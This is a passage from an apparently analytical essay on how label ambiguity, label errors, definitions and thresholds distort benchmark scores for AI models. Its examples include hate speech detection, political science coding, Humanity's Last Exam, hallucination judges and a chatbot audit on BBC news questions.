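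Some false alarms in that slice were unavoidable. The top 0.5% of 30,000 tweets is 150 tweets, and the Portuguese sample contains only 32 hateful ones, so even a perfect ranking would have included 118 non-hateful tweets. The high number of offensive tweets in the slice is more informative, because it suggests which tweets are hardest for the classifiers to distinguish from hate.

Other false alarms mentioned hate speech without expressing it. Someone who reports that a stranger shouted a slur at them repeats the slur without attacking anyone with it. Philosophers call this the use-mention distinction. In a separate check, Tonneau and colleagues searched the whole day's tweets for nine phrases that call for the killing of a protected group. Only 5 of the 90 matches were violent hate speech. The researchers don't break down the other 85, but many were probably tweets quoting or condemning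 such phrases. Language models can make the same mistake. GPT-4o's only false alarm in the Bluesky test from *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* was a satirical post that mocked Islamophobic reasoning.

The remaining false alarms depended on context or spelling. A remark such as "they should all go home" may refer to football fans or to immigrants, and often only the earlier messages show which. About 57% of the tweets in the language samples were replies, but GPT-5.1's prompt contained only the text of each tweet. A human moderator who can open the conversation has an easier task.

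This error analysis covers only the classifiers, and GPT-5.1's false alarms may be different. GPT-5.1's prompt excluded tweets that were merely offensive, political or profane, so the model may have flagged fewer of them as hate speech. The prompt had no such instruction about quoted hate. Adding one would be an easy way to test whether some of the model's false alarms come from the prompt rather than a lack of ability.

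### Hate without hateful words

Detectors also miss hate that contains no slur or threat. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, on ToxiGen, a collection of short machine-written texts about demographic groups. Over 98% of ToxiGen's toxic texts are implicit. The model was asked to classify 100 human-labelled texts for each of six groups.

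They tried three ordinary prompts: one without examples, one with a few, and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. They then built a system in which the model plays two roles. In the first, it gives a provisional verdict and flags whether advice is needed. If so, the system retrieves Wikipedia material about the group concerned, such as the history of racial segregation for a text that praises the old American South. The model then judges the text again as an adviser from that community, and the system combines the two opinions.

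| Group | No examples | Step-by-step reasoning | With community context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 75% | 82% | 80% |
| Asian people | 22% | 54% | 68% |
| Jewish people | 35% | 46% | 75% |
| Muslims | 33% | 56% | 79% |
| Women | 45% | 59% | 71% |
| LGBTQ people | 43% | 59% | 77% |
| Average | 42% | 59% | 75% |

Given a few examples and no reasoning, the model had an average recall of 51%. It found 17 percentage points more of the hateful texts when it reasoned first, and another 16 with the full system, which included community context. The false alarm rate was 3.1% with community context and 4.5% with step-by-step reasoning, so the added recall did not come from flagging more of everything. A score from the plain prompt alone would have greatly understated what the model can do.

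It is less clear that the background information caused the last 16 points, because the full system also gives the model a second look at difficult texts. Gajewska and colleagues did not test a second adviser without the Wikipedia material. They did test the first role alone, and it found only 35% of the hateful texts and none of those about LGBTQ people. That is worse than the plain prompt, perhaps because the first role is designed to ask for advice when unsure. The jump from 35% to 75% therefore exaggerates the value of context. For texts about Black people, the full system did slightly worse than step-by-step reasoning.

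Whether the texts that the full system still got wrong count as hate speech also depends on the definition. In one, the writer says that most of the staff who sell snacks and clean up at cinemas are Asian. In another, the writer asks why women are still fighting when they already have the vote. Gajewska and colleagues explain that the first reinforces a stereotype and the second belittles a wider struggle for equality. Many people would call the remarks prejudiced but not hate speech, and a platform that bans only direct attacks might well leave both online.

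Hostile texts that a named policy either allows or forbids would provide better evidence on this point. *SoftHateBench* (2026) tests detectors on hostile arguments written to comply with platform rules. According to Becker and colleagues' summary, many systems that catch explicit hate fail on these subtler versions. However, a moderator who enforces the rules as written would be correct to leave a permitted text alone.

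### False alarms on identity words

A detector can also flag a harmless text because it names a particular group. In an extreme case, Becker and colleagues found that Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, a precision of 15%. One of those harmless texts said that gay people are awesome and that its author was glad to be gay. All but one of the other detectors had similar trouble. Becker and colleagues suggest that the detectors react to the word "gay" because people have often used it as an insult online.

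There are reasons to doubt the size of this effect. Becker and colleagues attribute it to the thresholds they chose, and it did not appear when they repeated the analysis with the original study's results. The counts are also puzzling, because their new dataset was designed to have at most 486 texts per group, but Perspective supposedly flagged 595. The figures may come from another dataset or from a mistake in grouping the texts.

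Choosing a detector's threshold on a curated test set can cause false alarms later. Becker and colleagues set each detector's threshold where F1 was highest. When 46% of texts are hateful, a program that flags everything already has an F1 of 0.63, so maximising F1 does little to limit false alarms. On ordinary tweets, the same program would have an F1 of 0.006. A developer who tunes a detector on curated data and uses it on ordinary tweets will probably set the threshold too low, and harmless posts that mention a minority may be among the first wrongly flagged.

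GPT-5-mini's F1 also varied by group. It was 0.75 for texts about Asian people, 0.76 for texts about Black people and 0.96 for texts about Christians. These figures don't show whether the group names caused the differences, because the texts about each group may also have differed in difficulty and in how many were hateful.

### Definition, threshold and ability

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini flagged too much in these tests, while Gemini 2.5 Flash with a plain prompt wrongly flagged only 2% of harmless texts but missed more than half of the hateful ones. The tests used different models and texts, so the cause of this difference is uncertain. But the balance between misses and false alarms depends partly on how broadly a model interprets "hate", and instructions can change that without improving the model's understanding of the texts.

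*Beyond Hate* (2026), a study of content that combines images and text, found such differences between models with similar accuracy. Open models wrongly flagged very little but missed a lot of harmful content. When the researchers trained them with labels that separated intolerance towards a group from mere rudeness, the models missed less without a substantial increase in false alarms. This suggests that a clearer definition can help models distinguish harmful content from harmless content, as well as change how readily they flag it.

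GPT-5.1's prompt defined hate speech more broadly than the Twitter policy that annotators applied for the reference labels, and included "subtle or implicit negativity toward a group". A model that followed the prompt perfectly could therefore flag tweets that the annotators had correctly labelled as non-hateful. Suppose 0.5% of tweets fall under the prompt's definition but not under the policy. A perfect detector would flag these along with the 0.29% that are hateful under the policy, and its measured precision would be 37%. Nobody has measured the real share, but when hateful tweets are this rare, a small difference in definition can greatly reduce measured precision.

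Two other studies show that scores depend on what counts as a correct answer. *Explain the Flag* (2026) tested a detection system on datasets that treated borderline cases either strictly or permissively, and the system scored better on the strict version. Claude, Anthropic's model, did better than Llama-based models in English and French, but its precision fell in Greek. In *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model* (2025), Kou, Chen and colleagues had ten experts assign every applicable category to 15,063 toxic texts, which produced 24,034 labels, or about 1.6 per text. A benchmark that accepts only one category per text will therefore sometimes mark a valid answer as wrong.

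Labelled examples may convey a definition better than a description does. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) gave moderation models five similar posts with their labels before each decision. For one model, Jev, this improved both the ranking of posts and the final decisions. Tonneau and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 no such examples and did not ask it for a score, so their study does not measure how well it would apply Twitter's policy after seeing past decisions, or how well it would rank tweets. GPT-5.1 is also no longer OpenAI's latest model.

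A model can have very low precision and still make few errors overall. With 80% recall and 10% precision on these tweets, it would wrongly flag about one harmless tweet in 48 and classify about 98% of all tweets correctly. Human annotators would also fall well short of perfect recall. Tonneau and colleagues report how many annotators flagged each of 423 hateful tweets, and those counts imply that the average annotator flagged only about 61% of them.

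The low precision is still a problem for a platform that wants to remove tweets automatically, because hate speech is as rare on the platform as it is in the test. At one wrong flag per 48 harmless tweets, the model would have flagged about two million harmless tweets in these eight languages that day. But the low precision is weak evidence that GPT-5.1 understands hate speech worse than people do. To find out, researchers would need to give people and the model the same policy and context, and compare their error rates on the same tweets.

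## Labels that people dispute and labels that are wrong

People also dispute the reference labels in tasks other than hate speech detection. An item has label ambiguity if careful people, given the same instructions, defend different labels for it, and a label error if they agree that its reference label is wrong. Correcting the reference label fixes only label errors, because an ambiguous item has more than one defensible answer.

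### Fourteen political science studies

Political scientists often turn speeches, news reports and manifestos into data by having people apply a codebook, a document that defines each category and gives rules for difficult cases. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated this work for 14 published studies. For each study, they drew 100 texts at random and set one yes-or-no question to answer about every text, such as whether a campaign message attacks an opponent or whether a speech treats climate change as a security issue.

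Thirteen language models, from Mistral 7B (May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), labelled all 1,400 texts. Three PhD students trained in political science, who are also the paper's authors, labelled the same texts with the same codebooks. They didn't discuss difficult cases, because that would have given them information the models lacked. The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers, who each labelled 20 texts from one study.

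Agreement among the three coders varied widely by question. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87 for attacks on opponents but −0.02, about the level expected by chance, for emotive rhetoric in parliament, where it was unclear whether routine thanks and compliments counted as emotive. Nakamura and colleagues therefore split the studies into two groups of seven.

| | Studies with higher human agreement | Studies with lower human agreement |
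|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the three coders | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between model and coder (all models except Mistral 7B) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Texts that divided the coders | 135 of 700 | 260 of 700 |
| Model's agreement with a coder when the other two agreed | 89% | 81% |
| Model's agreement with a coder when the other two disagreed | 66% | 65% |

For the last two rows, the researchers set aside one coder at a time and called a text clear if the other two agreed on it and ambiguous if they did not. The coders' agreement rates imply that the coder set aside matched the other two on about 92% of clear texts in the first group and 81% in the second. The models did about as well, averaging 89% and 81%.

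The 66% is how often the models matched the majority label on texts where the coders disagreed. With three coders and a yes-or-no question, every disagreement is a two-to-one split, so someone who copied one coder at random for each text would match the majority 67% of the time.

The models also disagreed with one another more often on the texts that divided the human coders. In the first group of studies, two models picked at random gave different labels about 8% of the time when the coders were unanimous and 25% of the time when the coders were split.

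Nakamura and colleagues then rewrote one of the weaker codebooks, which covered what US officials told leaders during Cold War crises. The new version had clearer definitions, explicit rules about what to include and exclude, and guidance on mixed cases. Alpha among the coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the coders. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B did worse with the longer instructions.

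The coders had already labelled these texts once and had written the new rules themselves, so familiarity may explain part of their improvement. It can't explain the crowd workers' results, because each worker was randomly given only one version of the codebook. Two workers disagreed on a text about 42% of the time with the old codebook and 29% with the new one. The workers' agreement with the three coders rose from 60% to 66%, but that increase could be due to chance.

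### From shared disagreement to ambiguity

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a mismatch between a model and a human label is often due to an ambiguous text or rule, so researchers should not automatically count it as the model's error. Their argument has five premises:

1. The models and the coders applied the same written rules to the same texts.
2. The recent models disagreed with the coders about as often as the coders disagreed with one another.
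3. These disagreements were concentrated on the same texts.
4. If the models had a weakness that people lack, they would also have disagreed with people often on texts that people find clear.
5. Clearer rules reduced disagreement among people and between people and the more capable models.

The data support the first three premises well. The fourth rules out a weakness that only models have, but a text can be difficult without being ambiguous. People may disagree on the answer to a long multiplication, and models may get it wrong too, although it has a single correct answer. The fifth premise separates ambiguity from difficulty, since a better definition should help most when the old one left the answer open. However, the evidence for this premise comes from only one of the fourteen codebooks.

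The method also can't detect mistakes that people and models share, because it counts a text as clear even if all three coders and all the models misread it in the same way. Models learn from human writing and may have picked up some human biases from it. GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, also helped draft the codebooks, which could have made their wording easier for it to follow.

Another concern is that the authors did the coding themselves and knew what they hoped to find. As a check, they asked five outside specialists to label texts from two of the studies. On the 20 texts where the models agreed most, the specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time. On the 20 where the models agreed least, the specialists agreed with one another 60% of the time and matched the models' labels 56% of the time. Five people and 40 texts are a small sample, but the result makes it unlikely that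 the main pattern comes from the authors' labelling.

### Definitions and familiar names

A model might also agree with people without using the codebook's definition. Models learn the everyday meaning of "protest" from their training data, but researchers define the word in different ways. One well-known dataset counts rallies in support of a person, and another excludes them. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, tested whether models apply the definitions they are given. In one test they replaced the category names in a codebook with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1", and in another they swapped the names so that each was paired with the wrong definition. A model that follows the definitions should do as well in both tests as it does with the original names, but Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B did worse in both.

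Halterman and Keith also read a sample of Mistral 7B's answers to check whether the model or the reference label was wrong. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, 9 of 24 answers were correct. Twelve of the other 15 were mistakes in the model's reading or reasoning, and only one was due to a wrong reference label. On reports of US protests, about 10% of the 50 sampled items had a wrong reference label, but the model's mistakes were more than twice as common. For these small models, then, most mismatches with the human label were real errors.

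Newer models do much better on the same material. Nakamura and colleagues gave their 13 models 100 of the Pakistan reports and Halterman and Keith's 12-category codebook. Alpha with the original labels was 0.64 for GPT-5.5 and 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6, and averaged 0.46 for the three coders. The dataset dates from 2015, so the models may have seen some of it in training. Repeating the swapped-name test on them would show more directly whether they follow the definitions.

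### Shared uncertainty and confident contradiction

*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) proposes a sharper way to tell ambiguous items from unreliable models. If an item is ambiguous, models should hedge, none should lean consistently in one direction, and rewording the item without changing its meaning should not change a model's answer. If models instead give opposite answers with confidence and reverse them after such a rewording, the models are more likely to be at fault.

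Rhodes tested this by having four models label 832 conditions taken from rules that an AI agent might have to follow. The models had to decide whether a fixed check could settle each condition or whether it needed judgement. A program can check that a company keeps its logs for 24 months, for example, but not that a disclosure is adequate. The models' pairwise kappas were between 0.92 and 0.99 on clear cases, but only between 0.20 and 0.50 on conditions from the EU AI Act and US financial guidance.

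Rhodes then put the disputed conditions into neutral sentence templates that left the meaning unchanged, and did the same with conditions on which the models had agreed. The table gives the share of conditions on which each model contradicted its own earlier label.

| Model | Disputed conditions | Agreed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 7% |
| Claude Opus | 33% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 27% |
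| Claude Sonnet | 13% | 10% |

GPT-4o and Claude Opus were much less stable on the disputed conditions, but the other two models were not. When another model wrote the paraphrases, Claude Sonnet was also less stable on the disputed conditions (25% against 8%).

These reversals are weaker evidence against ambiguity than Rhodes suggests. The instructions forbade hedging, so the models had no way to express shared uncertainty. A model forced to choose on a borderline case may change its answer after a small nudge even if it understands the case. Nakamura and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave seven open models 64 versions of each prompt. Six of the models varied their labels more on texts that people disagreed about, which the researchers took as a sign of ambiguity.

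The disagreements between models are also partly systematic. GPT-4o classified 41 of the 231 regulatory conditions as ones a fixed check could settle, and Llama classified 145 that way. Llama's 145 included 39 of GPT-4o's 41, compared with about 26 expected if the choices were unrelated. The two models seem to rank the conditions similarly but use different thresholds, as a strict and a lenient human reader might.

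However, GPT-4o was more lenient than Llama on 73 rules for a credit agent. It classified 62 of them as rules a fixed check could settle, while Llama classified 48 that way. A consistently stricter standard would not produce this reversal, which is better evidence of unreliability than the changes after rewording.

A stronger test would let the models answer "unclear" and give people the same reworded conditions. If people also changed their answers, the wording or the rule would be a likely cause. Rhodes had only one person label 53 whole rules, so the study can't compare the models with how often people agree with each other. Rhodes also concedes that some conditions have no right answer. The four main models in the study are now old, and the one reasoning model added later was a small open one.

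In Rhodes's work, the share of EU AI Act conditions on which the models disagreed fell from 65% to 34% when they were given a step-by-step procedure and worked examples. Across all the regulatory text, the models became unanimous on 71 conditions that they had previously disputed. On those conditions, their new answers matched the reference label 57.7% of the time, compared with 49.3% for their earlier majority vote and 74.6% for always answering that a fixed check was enough. With eight different but equally correct examples, the models' consensus matched the reference label 75.9% of the time. These accuracies are uncertain because another language model supplied the reference labels, but they suggest that the rise in agreement after Nakamura and colleagues rewrote their codebook does not prove that the new labels are more accurate.

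### How a wrong label limits the score

The effect of label errors is easier to calculate. Let e be the share of items with a wrong label, a the model's accuracy on the other items, and m the share of wrong labels that its answers happen to match. Then

score = (1 − e) × a + e × m.

If every question has a single correct answer, a model that always gives that answer has a = 1 and m = 0, so it scores 1 − e. With 5% of labels wrong, it scores 95%.

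Label errors make up a larger share of a model's apparent failures as the model improves. Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong and that models' answers never match those labels. A model with 80% accuracy on the correctly labelled items loses 19 points out of 100 through its own mistakes and 5 through wrong labels. A model with 99% accuracy on those items loses about 1 point through its own mistakes and still loses 5 through wrong labels, so most of its apparent failures are faults in the benchmark.

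Wrong labels can also put models in the wrong order. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong. Model A is right on 95% of the correctly labelled items and matches 5% of the wrong labels, so it scores 86.0%. Model B is right on 93% of the correctly labelled items but matches 40% of the wrong labels, perhaps because it has memorised them or makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote them, so it scores 87.7% and ranks above Model A.

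### Cleaning older benchmarks

In February 2025, Vendrow and colleagues tried to measure how many of models' remaining errors on older benchmarks were due to faults in the benchmarks. They gave the questions to several frontier models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the answer keys and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. One contradictory word problem began with ten cattle stalls and later referred to twenty. They call the cleaned versions "platinum" benchmarks because a perfect score should be possible.

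| Benchmark | Questions before cleaning | Average errors per model before | Average errors per model after | Share of errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2.0 (reading) | 250 | 56.2 | 9.9 | 82% |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 300 | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 300 | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |
| MMLU (high-school mathematics) | 270 | 20.5 | 19.5 | 5% |

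The two word-problem benchmarks and the reading benchmark made models look much worse than they were. On Winograd and MMLU, nearly all of the models' errors were real. One Winograd question describes someone who stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

This search finds a wrong label only if at least one model gives a different answer. If every model gives the same wrong answer as the label, nobody inspects the question. Cleaning labels this way therefore tends to raise scores, because it restores marks that models lost for correct answers but leaves those they gained by matching a wrong label.

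The results are for models from January 2025 and are weak evidence about current ones. Even then, OpenAI's o1 at its highest reasoning setting made no errors on 10 of the 14 cleaned text benchmarks. The search method is still useful, and researchers have since applied it to harder tests. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, used several statistics exams and rechecked the answer key for each multiple-choice question that no more than one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam, so a student who answered all 25 correctly would have scored 92% on them. Other questions that nearly every model failed had correct keys, but some were hard and others depended on an image or an earlier question that the models did not see.

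### Hard exams

Label errors can build up in difficult benchmarks, whose designers often keep only questions that current models fail. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposed questions have a wrong answer key and that a model correctly answers 90% of the other 980. The designers keep the 98 sound questions that it failed. They also keep all 20 with a wrong key, because the model's correct answers to those are marked wrong. The share of questions with a wrong key rises from 2% to 17%.

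Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 specialist questions, is widely used to compare frontier models. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts review the benchmark's questions and answers, and compared the answers with repeated attempts by several models. Their own experts made the final decisions. For questions that seemed repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections.

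| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sound as published | 668 | 26.7% |
| Revised | 1,143 | 45.7% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 27.6% |

Some of the 1,143 revised questions had a flaw other than a wrong answer, such as an ambiguous or incomplete problem statement. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average with the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on items whose original problem or answer was wrong. If those items account for the whole increase, they make up about a quarter of the questions compared.

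The size of this gain is uncertain. The researchers used models' answers to help identify faulty questions, which favours corrections that raise models' scores. They also work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. But human experts made the final decisions, and such a large gain is hard to explain by selection alone. The low scores on the original exam were therefore probably in part a measurement artefact.

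Some of the 689 uncertain questions need rarer expertise than the reviewers had, and the experts could not agree on others. A model's answer to any of these questions is therefore weak evidence of its ability, whether or not it matches the published key.

### When a true answer counts as a hallucination

Some label errors come from a rule that measures the wrong thing. Researchers have built detectors that try to flag hallucinations, which are false or invented statements that a model presents as fact. To test a detector, they often have a model answer general-knowledge questions, then use a program or a model judge to compare each answer with a short reference answer. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the reference answer is "Canberra". If the model answers "Canberra" and correctly adds that the city is inland, a strict comparison would label the answer a hallucination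 because the reference does not support the extra detail.

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They had three small open models each answer the same 300 questions from three common datasets. A person labelled all 900 answers, counting an answer as a hallucination only if it contradicted the reference or contained a false specific claim. A second person independently labelled 300 of them, and the two sets of labels agreed with a kappa of 0.81, so the task was fairly clear to people.

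The researchers compared these labels with those of seven model judges. They used one prompt to have the judges check whether the reference supported the answer, and another to have them check whether the answer was factually correct. The table gives the share of each model's answers labelled as hallucinations, calculated from the judges' error counts.

| Source of the labels | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
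|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 44.7% | 38.0% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.4, support prompt | 81.0% | 79.3% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4, correctness prompt | 47.0% | 37.7% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, support prompt | 48.3% | 44.7% | 54.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, correctness prompt | 20.7% | 22.3% | 12.7% |

With the support prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged nearly twice as many of Mistral's answers for hallucination as the human annotator did. Claude Opus 4.7 was much closer to the annotator with the same prompt, so a more capable judge does not necessarily apply the intended rule. Changing the prompt removed most of GPT-5.4's excess. In a separate check, when Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra details from answers, the share of correct answers that a judge wrongly flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

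The ranking in the last row is wrong. The human annotator found the most hallucinations in Mistral's answers, but Llama-3-8B found the fewest there because it missed 117 of the 153. A better prompt did not make this small model a reliable judge.

Scoring detectors against GPT-5.4's support labels would also rank them wrongly. A perfect detector would flag the 153 Mistral answers that the annotator labelled as hallucinations and pass the other 147, but it would score only 52% against those labels. A program that flagged every answer would score 99%. The human labels are imperfect too, since most come from one person, but their errors could hardly explain a difference this large.

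### Recording the split

A benchmark can avoid some of these problems by keeping the annotators' individual answers instead of only the majority's. Whether it should depends on why they disagreed. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes of disagreement when annotators label text as safe or unsafe. Annotators may misunderstand the task, for example by judging the user's request when they should judge the chatbot's reply, which better training and checks can fix. The safety policy may be vague about a case, such as offensive language quoted for teaching, and then it needs a clearer rule. Annotators may also hold different values, in which case a clearer rule would favour one side and a majority vote would hide the other side's view.

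A soft label records the split itself. If three of five annotators call a post offensive, its soft label is 0.6, while its ordinary, or hard, label is simply "offensive". Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, trained models to give a confidence score with each verdict and compared it with the annotators' split. For a yes-or-no question, their measure of error reduces to

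error = |p − h|,

where p is the probability that the model gives to "offensive" and h is the share of annotators who chose it. For a post with a soft label of 0.6, the two ways of scoring give different results:

| Model's verdict | Confidence | p | Mark with the hard label | Error with the soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 95% | 0.95 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Offensive | 65% | 0.65 | 1 | 0.05 |
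| Not offensive | 55% | 0.45 | 0 | 0.15 |

The overconfident first verdict gets full marks under the hard label and the cautious third gets none, but the third scores higher than the first under the soft label. The researchers report that, in tests on sarcasm, sentiment and offensive language, their training brought the models' confidence closer to the annotators' split without making the models' verdicts less accurate.

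Soft labels need more annotators than most datasets have. If 60% of all possible annotators would call a post offensive, about 32% of random groups of five will still have a majority for "not offensive", giving a soft label of 0.4 or lower. A vote from someone who misread the post also counts as much as any other. Soft labels make little sense for a mathematics problem, where disagreement means that some annotators are wrong.

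Another option is to report a range, as Nakamura and colleagues suggest for studies that estimate how common something is. The same idea works for a benchmark score. If a test has 80 clear items and 20 ambiguous ones, a model that answers 76 of the clear items correctly scores between 76% and 96%, depending on how the ambiguous items are marked. On Humanity's Last Exam, the 689 uncertain questions alone would make this range 27.6 points wide.

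## Chatbots answering questions about the same day's news

A question about the news looks easier to mark than a tweet, because a published article gives the answer. The events are too recent to be in a model's training data, so the chatbot has to search the web, and its score measures the search as well as the model. In the audit by Suzgun and colleagues, most errors seemed to come from the search. Two later studies suggest that models also often misuse the pages they find.

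### Fourteen days of BBC questions

From February 9 to 22, 2026, the researchers collected each day's top 15 articles from six BBC services: US and Canada (English), Afrique (French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote 25 multiple-choice questions a day for each service. Six chatbots answered all 2,100 questions, for a total of 12,600 replies.

The questions were about details such as a figure, a date or a quotation. One Hindi question asked when and where a Lamborghini had crashed on a road in Kanpur. Each question had five options, and the wrong ones were plausible, such as a number close to the right one or a fact about someone else. The chatbots used their own search tools and could take the answer from any source.

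The study's website, *Commercial AI chatbots are becoming news intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues), also gives each chatbot's scores with and without answer options from the one-day check on April 6. The ranges in the last column show how much the three model judges differed.

| Chatbot | All questions | Hindi | Average of the other five languages | April 6, with options | April 6, free answers |
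|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 90.0% | 96.7% | 92.7% | 78.0 to 78.7% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 86.0% | 96.9% | 92.7% | 78.7 to 79.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% | 94.9% | 97.0% | 82 to 86% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 82.0% | 92.1% | 93.3% | 75.3 to 76.7% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 75.4% | 86.9% | 81.3% | 64.7 to 66.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 54.6% | 71.9% | 69.3% | 45.3 to 47.3% |
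| All six | 88.1% | 79.3% | 89.9% | 86.9% | 70.2 to 71.1% |

Every chatbot did worst in Hindi. Average accuracy was 79.3% in Hindi and 88.9% to 91.3% in the other languages. The gap remains when the weakest chatbot is excluded. The other five got about 16% of the Hindi questions wrong, compared with 5% to 8% in each other language, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers. Each chatbot's Hindi score is based on 350 questions and has a standard error of less than 3 points, so chance can't explain the pattern.

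The order at the top is less certain, because Gemini 3 Flash beat Grok 4 by only 0.6 points and may have had a slight advantage on questions it had written itself.

### Answers without options

Without options, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points on average, with drops ranging from about 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini. Suzgun and colleagues report that the chatbots ranked the same in both formats, but in the scores on their website, Claude 4.5 Sonnet came second with options and fourth without. The difference with options was a single question out of 150, and Gemini 3 Pro's scores cover only 100 questions, none in Hindi or French.

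Chatbots can guess some answers from the multiple-choice options. With search switched off, four of the chatbots still answered between 51% and 61% of the US and Canada questions correctly, compared with 20% for random guessing. They must have relied on background knowledge or on which options looked plausible.

People rarely give a chatbot five options, so the free-answer score is closer to what they would experience. But without options, a question may have several defensible answers. One question was about how many people had watched the singer Bad Bunny perform at the Super Bowl. The figure in the BBC article was 125 million, while Gemini 3 Pro found reports of 128.2 million and 135 million. In the free-answer format, a chatbot that replied "128.2 million" to a question like this could be marked wrong.

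Scores for whole replies are lower still. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that researchers for Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. That figure can't be compared directly with the audit's, because a long answer has more chances to go wrong. If a chatbot gets each fact right 96% of the time and its errors are independent, about 34% of its ten-fact replies will contain at least one error (1 − 0.96¹⁰).

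### How the researchers sorted the errors

Three model judges sorted the 1,497 errors into eight categories.

| What went wrong | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The search found nothing useful | 581 | 38.8% |
| The chatbot used a related source with different details | 490 | 32.7% |
| The answer was malformed | 137 | 9.2% |
| The model overrode the evidence with its own reasoning | 123 | 8.2% |
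| The model attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 67 | 4.5% |
| The model misread the correct source | 49 | 3.3% |
| The model confused dates or gave old information | 27 | 1.8% |
| The model dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 23 | 1.5% |

Suzgun and colleagues count the first two categories as failures of retrieval (the search for evidence). At least two of the three judges agreed on about 91% of the errors. All three disagreed on the other 141, which were settled by a fixed order of priority. Even if that rule put all 141 in the first two categories, at least two judges would still have placed 930 errors there, or 62% of the total. Most errors therefore count as retrieval failures regardless of the tie-breaking rule, but this result depends on the judges' shared reading of the categories, which the researchers have not yet compared with human judgements.

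Some errors fit more than one category. After a school shooting in Canada, one question asked when a town councillor had learned that his wife was safe. The article gave the time as after 17:00. Gemini 3 Pro answered 15:30, which it got by adding the "more than two hours" that the lockdown had lasted to the shooting's start time of 13:20. This was a search failure, because the model hadn't found the councillor's account, but the model also presented a guess as an answer.

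### The share of merchant mariners who are Indian

Suzgun and colleagues illustrate the second category with a Hindi question from February 9 that asked what percentage of the world's working merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%. GPT-5 chose "ten percent", citing Sagar Sandesh, a website Stanford HAI describes as an English-language industry portal. According to the researchers, the search returned an English source instead of the Hindi article, and the model accurately reported the figure in that source.

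However, the question never mentions the BBC, so someone who read it without the article would take it as a question about the world, and 7% is a doubtful answer to that. India's shipping regulator, the Directorate General of Shipping, had already given a figure of about 12% the previous October in its presentation *Maritime SheEO Conference* (2025). BIMCO and International Chamber of Shipping's *Seafarer Workforce Report* (2026), the industry's own count, includes 311,936 Indians among 2,565,580 seafarers, or 12.2%. News On AIR's *India becomes world's second-largest supplier of seafarers* (2026) gives India's share in earlier editions as 5.2% in 2015 and 6% in 2021. The BBC's 7% is closer to these older figures.

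The industry counts certified seafarers who are available for work, so a narrower definition of "working" might still support 7%. But "twelve percent" was also one of the options, and a chatbot that relied on the regulator and chose it would have been marked wrong. GPT-5's answer matches neither figure and was probably wrong too. The example is still poor evidence that a chatbot must find the Hindi article to answer correctly.

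Other published examples have similar problems. Grok 4 averaged the audience figures for each season of the television series *Dawson's Creek*, got 4.95 million, and chose "five million". It was marked wrong because the BBC had written "about six million". The researchers corrected four faulty labels and acknowledge that others are doubtful, which they plan to check more closely. Disputed labels can't have lowered the Russian scores of Gemini 3 Flash or Grok 4 by more than 2 points, since both scored 98%. In Hindi, the best chatbot missed 10% of the questions, so disputed labels could have had a larger effect.

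The instructions for writing questions in *LiveNewsBench* (2026), another test of news search, would have prevented some of these cases. They require each question to be clear to someone who has not seen the article and to avoid facts that are likely to change, such as the number of victims. The audit included such a question, about how many of the nine people killed in the Canadian shooting were children. The BBC article gave six, and GPT-5 answered five, citing *People* magazine.

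### Language, search or access

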